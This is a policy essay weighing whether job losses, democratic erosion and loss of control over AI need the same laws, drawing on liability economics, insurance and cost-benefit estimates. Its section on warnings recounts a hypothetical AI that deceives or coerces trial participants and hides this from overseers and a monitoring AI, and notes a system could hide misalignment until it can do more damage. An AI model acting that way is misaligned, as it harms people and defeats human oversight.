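# Whether Long-Term and Near-Term AI Risks Call for the Same Policies

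## The dispute and what "near-term" and "long-term" mean

Worries about artificial intelligence fall into two broad groups. Near-term concerns are about harms that AI is already causing or will probably cause soon, such as lost jobs, biased decisions and disinformation. Long-term concerns are about severe and lasting harm from AI much more capable than today's. The most extreme is existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The name "long-term" is traditional and does not imply a distant date. People with either kind of concern want governments to act, and they have argued for at least ten years over whether they want the same policies.

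Three risks come up repeatedly in that argument. Labour displacement means that people lose work, or never get hired, because AI does the task. Democratic erosion means the weakening of elections, public debate, civil liberties or checks on power. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests.

People tend to confuse two questions in this dispute. The first is about policy instruments, the specific tools of government, such as a testing duty, a tax, a ban or a liability rule (a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened). Would a government that feared only job losses pass the same laws as one that feared only loss of control over AI? The second is about priorities, or how people rank problems when there is too little money, attention or legislative time to address them all. A trade unionist and a researcher who fears extinction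 may both support a law that makes developers test their models before release, but still disagree about which problem should come first.

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US executive branch, gave an early official answer about laws in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Its technology committee judged that general AI, meaning a system at least as able as a person across the full range of mental tasks, was at least decades away. The committee held that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near-to-medium term whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified. It said the best way to prepare for the speculative risks was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible and to fund some research on longer-term capabilities.

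The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of superhuman AI, reprinted the passage in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) and called the result "very promising". MIRI liked the committee's recommendation to fund longer-term research, but the two ranked the problem of superintelligence very differently. The committee had written that worries about superintelligence "should not be the main driver of public policy for AI".

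### Presentists and futurists

The idea of two opposed groups of experts owes much to Baum's *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Baum called the groups "presentists", who think attention should go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who think it should go to radically transformative AI that may come later. He traced the futurists to the field's first decades, when I.J. Good warned in 1965 of machines that would improve themselves and leave human intelligence far behind. The early predictions failed, funding and confidence shrank, and most researchers turned to narrow systems for particular jobs, which gave rise to the presentists. The divide sharpened in the 2010s because deep learning began to yield useful products and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) led people to take the futurists seriously.

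The presentists disagreed. Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* in 2016 that hand-wringing over an existential threat was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", and pointed to sexism and racism in systems already in use. Her argument is an early form of the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Another researcher, Oren Etzioni, suggested that AI more than 25 years away did not merit attention. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that it could merit attention.

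Baum wanted to reconcile presentists and futurists. He argued that they have no reason to disagree about activities that help with both near-term and long-term AI, "because either position yields the same prescriptions". He offered three: persuading more AI researchers to care about social effects, technical research on avoiding unintended harm, and policy. His case is weakest on policy. Expertise inside government would plausibly help with any AI problem. But another of his examples, a rule that developers choose the design more beneficial to society, would still apply however the technology changed mainly because it leaves open everything the two groups disagree about.

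Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) made a related case in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, which described "two seemingly separate communities of researchers" and argued that the apparent separation was a mistake. In their view, people who worry about the distant future should care about present policy, because research directions, rules and collaborations chosen now could shape what comes later. People who work on privacy or bias could use the other community's forecasting and contingency planning. This claim is weaker than the White House committee's, because two groups can help each other even if their concerns call for different laws.

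The dispute reached a much larger public in 2023, when *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The open letter collected 31,810 signatures. It raised both near-term and long-term concerns, asking in a single paragraph whether people should let machines fill information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, and risk losing control of civilisation. Its requests also covered both: new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to tell real content from synthetic, audits, liability for harm, public money for technical safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy".

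Other researchers who work on AI's harms still objected to the letter because they thought it gave speculative risks too much attention and disregarded damage the industry was already doing (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024, *Views on AI aren't binary*).

Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...", such as pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the organisers' announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*. In the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use, misinformation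 and disempowerment as immediate risks that society must deal with at the same time.

The pause letter proposes a long list of policy instruments but doesn't rank the risks behind them. The extinction statement ranks one risk level with nuclear war but proposes no instruments. Readers therefore can't tell from these texts what the letter's signatories feared most or which laws the statement's signatories would vote for.

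### Four dimensions under two labels

What do "near-term" and "long-term" measure? Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went through the published definitions and found that writers used the words for several things at once. Miles Brundage's guide to AI policy from 2017 is one of their examples. He defined near-term issues by date, as those that society is grappling with today, and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only or mainly once AI is much more advanced. An issue can be both, or neither. Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four dimensions:

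- Capabilities: does the problem come from AI systems that exist now, or from much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: do the effects on society come at once, or far into the future?
- Certainty: do people understand the problem fairly well, or is it speculative?
- Extremity: does the work cover harms of every size, or does it give precedence to the very largest?

Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are all matters of degree. The first two both concern time, but their timescales can differ, since a system already in use can have effects that last for generations. On this account, certainty and extremity are better understood as reasons people have for choosing a problem. Some want to work on what they can observe, and others on what could do the most damage. These aims conflict because the largest harms tend to be the most speculative.

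Under these definitions, the three risks fall roughly as follows. These are judgements, and a reader with different forecasts would classify some of the risks differently.

| | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour displacement | Current systems for some tasks; far more advanced ones for nearly all work | Begin now; could outlast a working life | Mechanism clear, size in dispute | From one trade to most paid work |
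| Democratic erosion | Current systems suffice for much of it | Begin now; could last decades | Mechanism plausible, AI's share hard to isolate | From one election to a whole political order |
| Loss of control | Mostly systems more capable than today's | Forecasts range from within a year to never; possibly permanent | Lowest of the three; experts far apart | Up to extinction |

Dividing the risks by capabilities puts job losses and damaged elections on one side and loss of control on the other, which is the division most people have in mind. Dividing them by how long the damage lasts puts democratic erosion on the same side as loss of control, since a country that has lost its independent courts may wait a generation to get them back. Dividing them by certainty sets labour displacement somewhat apart from the other two. Extremity does not separate the risks cleanly, because each ranges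 so widely in severity. Labour displacement includes both the disappearance of a single occupation and the end of nearly all paid work, and the end of paid work is closer to the risks that concern futurists than to the job losses a redundancy scheme is meant to handle.

Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that this confusion would lead researchers to neglect whatever falls between the two clusters, such as the lasting effects of algorithms already in use, or the state of a whole sector five to ten years ahead. They also thought it made people argue past one another. For example, Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument never assumed that superintelligence was imminent. The two men actually disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it in advance.

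Other differences are moral. A person who thinks society owes most to its worst-off members will probably work on AI and social justice whatever they believe about superintelligence. Some differences are factual, and the most important is over how fast AI will improve. If it improves slowly, there is time to solve today's problems before the more advanced ones arrive.

### A date that moved

In 2016, it was easy to believe there was time to spare. A White House committee put general AI decades away, though it also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers saw at least an even chance of human-level AI by 2040. In an interview that MIRI excerpted, Barack Obama spoke of a timescale of 30 or 50 years and expected future generations to see the problem coming and work out what to do.

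Ten years later Paul Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. He later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and has recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run affairs on Earth as humans do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would have as little success as a private citizen taking on the US military. This is the strongest form of loss of control. He put the chance of it happening within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible.

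A week later, he estimated in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly more than 10 per cent if developers move at full speed without precautions. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slows down. He said the world had moved on from "some hypothetical risk at some point in the future". He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

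These numbers are one expert's judgement, not the result of a formula, but others hold similar views. At the same event, Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). In an interview with Tom Reed recorded in June 2026, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who saw perhaps a 20 per cent chance that misaligned AI will have ended normal life within a year.

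Many people reject all of this. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI hype, disputed a warning that humanity might be gone in five years. He added that AI is already causing harm and that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. Wennerberg recalls that the audience laughed when he asked, at a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, why activists against existential risk and protesters against data centres interact so little.

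The two sides still disagree, but about a different one of the four dimensions. In 2016, Etzioni could say that the danger lay beyond any sensible time horizon. Marcus and Christiano disagree about how likely the event is within the same few years. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) divides what he calls the "superintelligence perspective" into claims about imminent self-improvement, superintelligence and social transformation, and observes that each combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. A sceptic can accept the direction but doubt the speed, a position that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" don't cover.

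The change also affects the White House committee's advice, which made sense if governments had decades to deal with present problems, build up competence, fund some research, and meet the larger danger later with better tools. Christiano's dates don't leave them that much time. He told Patel that laboratories should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, a measure nobody would arrive at by starting from privacy or bias in hiring. A short horizon also means that the same legislators have to address both kinds of concern in the same session, when they could once have taken them in turn.

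### Whether there are two camps at all

Bristow and colleagues regard the division into two camps as a caricature, and they object first to its terms. They consider "near-term" inaccurate because discrimination and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, and "long-term" inaccurate because uncontrollable systems may do significant harm within a decade. The labels can also make people who work on the first set of problems seem short-sighted and those who work on the second seem far-sighted. The usual substitutes, "ethics" and "safety", are no better. Calling only one group "ethics" overlooks that concern for distant generations is also an ethical position, and reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a person wrongly arrested on a biased system's advice was never unsafe.

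The dispute also involves far more than two groups. Accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, belong to neither the near-term nor the long-term camp, and neither do many security professionals, open-source developers, regulators and people in poorer countries. People's opinions on extinction risk do not reliably predict whether they think AI companies hold too much power or whether they think recent progress is real. Individuals also often worry about both near-term and long-term risks. Hinton signed the extinction statement, and he also told Goldberg (2026), a writer at the University of Toronto, that the harms AI can do include corrupted elections and massive job losses.

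This is a good objection to sorting people, but a much weaker one to sorting worries. Bristow and colleagues identify a disagreement that remains even without the stereotypes. One side thinks that continued progress will eventually produce agents nobody can control, and the other thinks this is negligibly likely, if not impossible, in the foreseeable future. That difference leads to disputes about urgency, about which regulations are proportionate, and about how far money and attention spent on one problem come at the expense of another. Bristow and colleagues report that both sides support "many of the same policy proposals". This suggests that some proposals don't have support from both sides, and "same" can cover several quite different situations.

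### Four relations between policies

Take the policy that would best address one risk and the policy that would best address another. They can stand in four relations.

- Identical: a person who cared about only one of the two risks, whichever it was, would choose the same instrument in the same form.
- Compatible: the instruments differ, but a government can adopt both, and neither makes the other less effective or harder to afford.
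- Competing for resources: a government could adopt both if it had enough money, staff and legislative time, but it does not, so more of one means less of the other.
- Conflicting: one policy makes the other risk worse, or defeats the other policy, and no amount of money would cure this.

The demands in the pause letter provide examples. A liability rule for harm caused by AI might be identical for job applicants and for people who fear runaway systems, but only if both groups would write it in the same words, which is a hard condition to meet. Watermarks on synthetic images and tracking of large computing clusters look compatible. Technical safety research and institutions that cushion economic disruption compete for public money if they are funded from the same budget. Policies can also conflict. Bristow and colleagues report a complaint that talk of existential risk encourages burdensome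 rules that lock in the advantages of large corporations. If that is right, a rule meant to prevent loss of control also concentrates private power, and anyone worried about democratic erosion has a reason to oppose it.

Which of the four words applies depends on the circumstances. Two programmes that compete when funding is tight are compatible when there is enough for both. A larger budget will not remove a conflict, but redrafting a policy sometimes can, for example by exempting small firms.

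The earlier positions differ along these lines. The White House committee asserted that near-term and long-term risks called for nearly identical policies in all areas, as long as general AI remained distant. Baum asserted that the policies were identical for a chosen set of activities and made no claim about the rest. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that the two agendas were compatible and that each community's work was of some use to the other. Crawford argued that they competed, pointing to the millions of dollars and the many conferences that warnings about superintelligence had attracted while discriminatory systems were already in use.

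## Which features of a risk decide what policy fits it

Two concerns are likely to call for the same policy if their harms come about in similar ways, and knowing when a harm will occur helps little in judging that. When a man fells a tree onto his neighbour's garage, the damage is immediate, and governments mostly leave the case to the courts. They have written safety rules for asbestos, which made workers ill decades after they breathed it in. The delay matters because after thirty years a sick worker may be unable to prove who exposed him, and the company may have no money left. But a harm that occurs next week can be just as hard to trace, or too large for anyone to pay for.

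The tree and asbestos examples come from Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard. In the 1980s he worked out when lawsuits control a danger well enough and when a government needs to set safety rules before harm occurs. His reasoning also applies to AI, though he was not writing about it.

### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

Liability for harm gives people a reason to be careful without an official telling them how. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether liability works better than safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for all the harm, whether that party might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

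Liability often fits better than rules because the people who create a risk know more about it than a regulator does, as a householder does about a tree in their own garden. Officials have the advantage when a danger is obvious to everybody, like driving explosives through a tunnel, or when judging it takes medical or ecological expertise that few firms have. Liability also costs less to run, because courts act only after somebody gets hurt, while inspectors have to check even those who are already careful. Rules fit better when the harm could exceed everything a firm owns or when its victims are unlikely to sue, because the firm will then take too little care. Victims may not sue because they can't trace the harm or because each of them lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

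Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, had already put the core of this argument into mathematical form. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm an accident would do. Society does best when the firm chooses x to make this total as small as possible:

x + p(x) · h

A firm that faces only liability minimises a different total. If q is the chance that its victims sue and y is everything it owns, the firm's total is

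x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where min(h, y) means the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller. The two totals are the same when victims always sue and the firm can always pay. Otherwise the firm takes too little care. Neither expression contains a date.

A regulator doesn't know how much harm each firm could do, so it has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. Shavell illustrated this with a hypothetical example in which parties' accidents would do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. The best standard without liability requires every party to spend $86.12 on care. If the parties are also liable, the best standard depends on how much they own and how often victims sue.

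| Assets | Chance that victims sue | Better tool if the government can use only one | Best standard alongside liability | Parties whose behaviour the standard changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those who would do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those who would do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | Safety rule | $86.12 | All |

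Liability lets the regulator relax the rule, because the threat of a lawsuit already leads the more dangerous parties to spend more on safety than the rule requires. If the parties have too few assets and are too unlikely to be sued, liability adds nothing and the regulator has to set the full standard. In intermediate cases, the best policy uses both, with the rule as a minimum. Shavell noted that the law generally works this way already, since a firm that has obeyed the rules can still lose a lawsuit.

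For AI, some of Shavell's considerations favour liability and others favour rules. Companies' greater knowledge of their own models favours liability. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants tort law, the law under which people sue for harm, to govern the most capable AI models. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that government agencies understand these models less well than the companies that train them. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that even sophisticated lists of risks cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only once people use a system. But nobody could pay for the worst harms, which favours rules.

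### A hiring tool and a catastrophe

Suppose a hiring tool has a 20 per cent chance of doing $50 million of harm to applicants through biased decisions. The expected harm, meaning the chance multiplied by the size, is $10 million. A $2 million precaution that halves the chance would reduce the expected harm by $5 million. If the firm has $50 million and expects its victims to sue, the precaution would also save the firm $5 million in expected damages, so the firm will buy it without a regulator telling it to.

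Now suppose a much more capable system has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm, and the firm responsible owns $10 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, so a precaution that costs $200 million and halves the chance would save society $500 million. But the firm can't lose more than the $10 billion it owns, so its expected loss is only $10 million. The precaution would reduce that loss by $5 million, so a firm that considers only its own money will not spend $200 million on it.

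Each dollar spent on either precaution prevents $2.50 of expected harm, so the two are equally good value for society. The firm with the hiring tool gets back the full $2.50 for each dollar it spends, while the firm with the dangerous system gets back 2.5 cents.

Different numbers would lead to different policies. A company with more than $400 billion to lose would buy the $200 million precaution out of self-interest. Compulsory insurance would help only a little with the smaller firm, because with $20 billion of cover priced exactly to the risk, the precaution would save the firm $15 million in total.

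The hiring example is just as sensitive. If the firm thinks its victims have less than a 40 per cent chance of suing it, it will expect the precaution to save less than $2 million and will skip it. It may well think so, because rejected applicants seldom learn why they were rejected. A government may therefore need a rule even though the harm is present-day and the firm can afford to pay for it, but the rule could be modest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of insurance for AI systems that act with little supervision, points out that compulsory records of a system's inputs and outputs give investigators evidence that they could hardly reconstruct later. A duty to keep such records makes lawsuits possible, and so achieves part of what a much stricter rule would.

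### Harms that nobody can undo

If society can undo a harm, a government can make policy by trial and error. It can let firms sell hiring tools, wait for complaints, and tighten the law if the tools discriminate. Courts can award lost wages, and the seller can withdraw the product. This approach works only if people are still able to correct the mistake. As Weil points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposals, nobody can sue after human extinction, or after misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) has enslaved humanity.

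Lesser harms can also be permanent. Once copies of a dangerous model are circulating freely, no court can recall them. The legal scholar Matthew Scherer argued that AI systems may be hard to control once they exist, but that this doesn't make their development harder to regulate. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) cites him among those who prefer rules set beforehand. Democratic erosion can also be permanent, and it can defeat liability directly, because victims have nowhere to sue once the government has taken over the courts.

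Liability and gradual reform are useful when society can still correct a problem after harm occurs. AI companies already face wrongful-death suits, for example, and although a death is irreversible for the victim, society can still change the product before more people die. When the harm would take away people's ability to correct it, a government has to rely on prevention. How much it should spend on preventing a very unlikely disaster depends partly on what people owe to later generations.

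### Harms that come without warning

Trial and error also works only if the early errors are small. After an aviation accident, investigators examine maintenance schedules, training and communication as well as the part that broke, so the lessons from one failure can prevent many others. AI incidents have also served as warnings. Trout and colleagues trace the worst incidents from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025, and infer that the maximum severity is rising.

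Weil gives a hypothetical example of a useful warning of loss of control. An AI system is running a clinical trial of a risky new drug and can't recruit enough people honestly. It deceives or coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers and from a less capable AI system assigned to monitor it. The participants fall ill and sue. The company now knows that its system was misaligned, and a court can still set damages for the harm. A system with larger goals might have hidden its misalignment until it could do far more damage.

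The main reason to treat loss of control differently from most present harms is that it may give little warning. If a system can behave well until it is able to do serious damage, a clean record is weak evidence of safety, and a government that waits for small failures may never see one in time. Governments therefore have to act on tests and forecasts, which are worse evidence than an accident report but are available before the accident. Biased hiring is much easier to monitor, because a regulator can compare thousands of a tool's decisions and find a pattern that no single applicant could see.

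### One model or many people's choices

Some harms come from a defect in a single model. Three companies' models underlie more than 80 per cent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one defect can affect many businesses at once. Insurers find this difficult because they rely on losses being independent. They can pay for one burnt house because the rest of the city isn't burning. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It concluded that dependence on a few underlying models was the clearest new problem for insurers, and that most AI risks, such as invented facts or gradually declining accuracy, do not share it. Today's models can therefore cause a harm with two features of a catastrophe, a single source and losses too large to insure. Testing those models before release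 is a sensible response to both.

Harm can also depend on what customers do. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that lawsuits suit many AI harms but are a weak way to govern the development of the most capable models, where the main worry is that a customer will misuse the model and injure someone else. Judges and juries would have to decide how much the developer should have done to prevent the misuse, with little established practice to guide them.

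Other harms can occur without any misuse or malfunction. For example, thousands of employers may each lawfully use AI to do without a few staff. A safety test would find no defect, and the workers would have nobody to sue. A government that wants to help them has to respond to the job losses themselves, for example through taxes, benefits or retraining. Weil (2024) argues in *The limits of liability* that AI-generated misinformation and election interference are likewise unlikely to lead to successful claims. He also thinks liability has little influence on governments, because they can often claim immunity and their officials respond more to political pressure than to the prospect of damages.

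Sorting risks this way splits up the usual near-term and long-term groups. Biased hiring and mass job losses are both near-term concerns, but liability can work for biased hiring and does almost nothing for someone who loses a job to a well-made product. For a regulator, a defect in a model that thousands of firms use today is more like loss of control than like biased hiring or mass job losses.

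### Charging for a disaster nobody could pay for

Weil accepts that ordinary damages can't deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the firm or destroy the courts. He proposes making the firm pay for that risk earlier, when its system does a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. Courts would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victims' losses, to reflect the disaster that could have happened.

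In his clinical trial example, a hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. This makes the company pay for the risk of a catastrophe whose damages it could never pay if it happened.

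The proposal also includes strict liability, under which victims needn't prove that the company was careless, and compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. A company that can't persuade an insurer to cover it, or raise enough capital to cover itself, can't deploy its system. Weil admits that the insurance requirement is partly a safety rule. The same combination appears in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Harvard Law School's announcement of a talk he gave there.

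The punitive damages face serious legal obstacles. American courts normally require malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award punitive damages many times larger than the compensation. In Weil's example the ratio is 200 to 1. He thinks state courts could change these rules, but that legislation is more likely to. He also thinks legislation would work faster, because companies need to know the rule before they build the system.

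The proposal also depends on near misses being frequent enough. If every deployment by the firm that owns $10 billion were certain to produce a near miss, a court could charge the firm $1 billion, or $500 million if it had bought the precaution. Spending $200 million on the precaution would then save the firm $500 million. If only one deployment in ten produces a near miss, and the precaution doesn't change that, the expected saving falls to $50 million and the firm does nothing. The court could restore the incentive by multiplying the award by ten, but that comes to $10 billion, which is everything the firm has. If near misses are rarer still, the full award is more than the firm could pay, and the original problem returns.

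Weil concedes that his approach fails where warnings are unlikely. He also worries that the cheapest way to prevent the small harms may do little to prevent the large one. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he agrees that companies could eliminate the warnings while leaving most of the danger in place. He proposes that courts award punitive damages only to the extent that preventing the small harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. This is sensible, but a jury would have to settle a question on which specialists disagree.

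Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts could do this well. He expects their estimates to vary widely, and he thinks companies may find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Weil answers such doubts by arguing that every policy on AI risk relies on some estimate of the danger, and that a jury that has seen a system fail knows more than a regulator did before anyone used it. His argument is persuasive when a system has already failed.

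Trout would have the government charge developers in advance, with a fee for each training run of a model above a certain size. The fee would match the estimated risk of disaster. The firm in the example would pay $1 billion without the precaution and $500 million with it, so it would buy the precaution even if no near miss happened. To set the fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers themselves, using a scoring method that rewards honest answers. Trout recognises that no government could pay compensation after an existential catastrophe, but the fee would still work as a tax on dangerous activity.

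Private insurers are unlikely to cover the whole gap. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what the insurance market can cover. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer policies worth billions of dollars by 2030 if they cooperate, but billions would cover only a small part of a trillion-dollar loss. For disasters on that scale, the group suggests several arrangements, including government guarantees and a mutual insurer, which the AI companies would own jointly. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, argues for the mutual on the grounds that companies with their own money at stake would enforce standards on one another, review one another's incidents and pool safety research.

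### Ranking risks on a chart

Shavell's considerations help a government choose a tool, but not decide which risk to deal with first. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, suggest that people with near-term and long-term concerns could discuss this more productively if they borrowed the ordinary methods of corporate risk management. The central one is the risk matrix, a chart with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Sætra and Danaher tentatively place runaway AI that causes human extinction at low likelihood and very high impact, and bias and discrimination at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. They stress that these positions are hypothetical and that a proper assessment might change them a lot.

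Once a risk is on the chart, an organisation has four standard responses:

- Tolerate it, which means accepting the risk for now.
- Treat it, by making changes that reduce it.
- Transfer it, so that somebody else bears the loss.
- Terminate the activity that causes it.

The moratorium in the 2023 pause letter is an example of termination. A company could instead acknowledge the warning about extinction and tolerate the risk. Sætra and Danaher remark that transfer is attractive to companies but not to society. The firm with $10 billion has in effect transferred $990 billion of a possible trillion-dollar loss to its victims, who never agreed to bear it.

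Two principles govern the choice among these responses. Proportionality means that the effort should match the level of risk. Alignment means considering the risks together, so that the response to one fits with the response to another; the term doesn't refer here to the goals of AI systems. Sætra and Danaher compare AI to a chemicals company that faces both toxic spills and the eventual end of its carbon-intensive business, and whose managers, if competent, would work on both. The comparison is a good argument against the view that taking one risk seriously means dismissing the other. It is less useful to a legislature with time for only one bill, because a divided public has no equivalent of the single board that can settle a company's priorities.

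People can use the matrix to rank risks only if they roughly agree on the likelihoods. At a 0.1 per cent chance, the trillion-dollar catastrophe has an expected harm 100 times that of the hiring tool. At one in 100,000 the two are equal, and below that the hiring tool's expected harm is larger. The $200 million precaution is worthwhile for society only if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.04 per cent. An expert who says 0.1 per cent and one who says 0.03 per cent would therefore give opposite advice on it, though both would put the catastrophe in the "low likelihood, very high impact" corner. Real disagreements are far wider. Christiano's estimate for full-speed development would move loss of control to the top of both axes, while Marcus would leave it near the bottom for likelihood.

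Some critics object that deciding which risks to measure is already a political act, because it favours certain people's concerns and treats certain futures as open for discussion. Sætra and Danaher take this objection seriously, and they expect some critics to refuse to draw up a matrix with people who fear extinction. The worked examples support the critics on one point. A single hiring tool with an expected harm of $10 million looks trivial beside a catastrophe with an expected harm of $1 billion, but a hundred such tools have the same expected harm as the catastrophe. Whoever decides whether the chart has an entry for one tool or for the whole industry therefore largely decides the ranking, even if the arithmetic is correct.

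Both problems affect the choice of policy tool less. A firm with $10 billion can pay only 1 per cent of a trillion-dollar loss, so a precaution saves it 1 per cent of what it saves everyone else, however likely the catastrophe is. People whose estimates of that likelihood differ a thousandfold can therefore agree that the threat of paying damages will not make the firm careful enough, though they may still disagree about whether the danger justifies a law.

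## Whether concern for future generations changes what policy is justified

The methods that governments use to judge road safety suggest that a voter who cares only about people already alive should support many policies against existential risk. If so, the case for those policies does not depend on longtermism, which holds that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now, because far more people may live later than are alive today. Strong longtermists add that the best actions available now owe most of their value to their effects on the far future. People may therefore disagree about how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe for reasons other than how much they care about future generations.

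### What people pay to avoid a small risk

Governments often spend money to save people they can't identify, for example by putting barriers along a motorway. To decide how much to spend, they estimate what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. Economists infer this from the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs, from spending on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, or from surveys. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life. The figure applies only to small risks spread over many people, and is not a sum for which someone would agree to die.

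At $10 million per life, removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's economic output per person in the United States, about $85,000, but the reduction in risk protects all the years a person has left. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 per person. Across 340 million Americans, it prevents 340,000 expected deaths and is worth $3.4 trillion, without counting people in other countries or anyone not yet born.

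### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, made a fuller version of this calculation with deliberately cautious assumptions. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the coming century, they adopt the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of a 10 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 per cent chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85 per cent per decade. An American would have roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

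Their package includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value that reduction as follows:

1. At least five in nine people would die in a catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points. In a population of 330 million, that saves 181,500 expected lives.
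2. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the range the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the government pays all the costs at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7 per cent a year reduces the value to $646 billion.
4. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, which is still more than the package costs.

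Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of how much the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe, which would make the package much better value for money. Their evidence for even 0.1 points is thin. They ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit what people know about this one, and find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

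The total is also a poor guide to AI spending, because about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion they itemise goes on biological threats and at most $10 billion on AI safety and governance. On their cautious assumptions, and counting only the benefits to Americans alive today, the AI portion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 50,000. A reduction of that size is much easier to believe than one of 1 in 1,000.

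### How much safety money can buy

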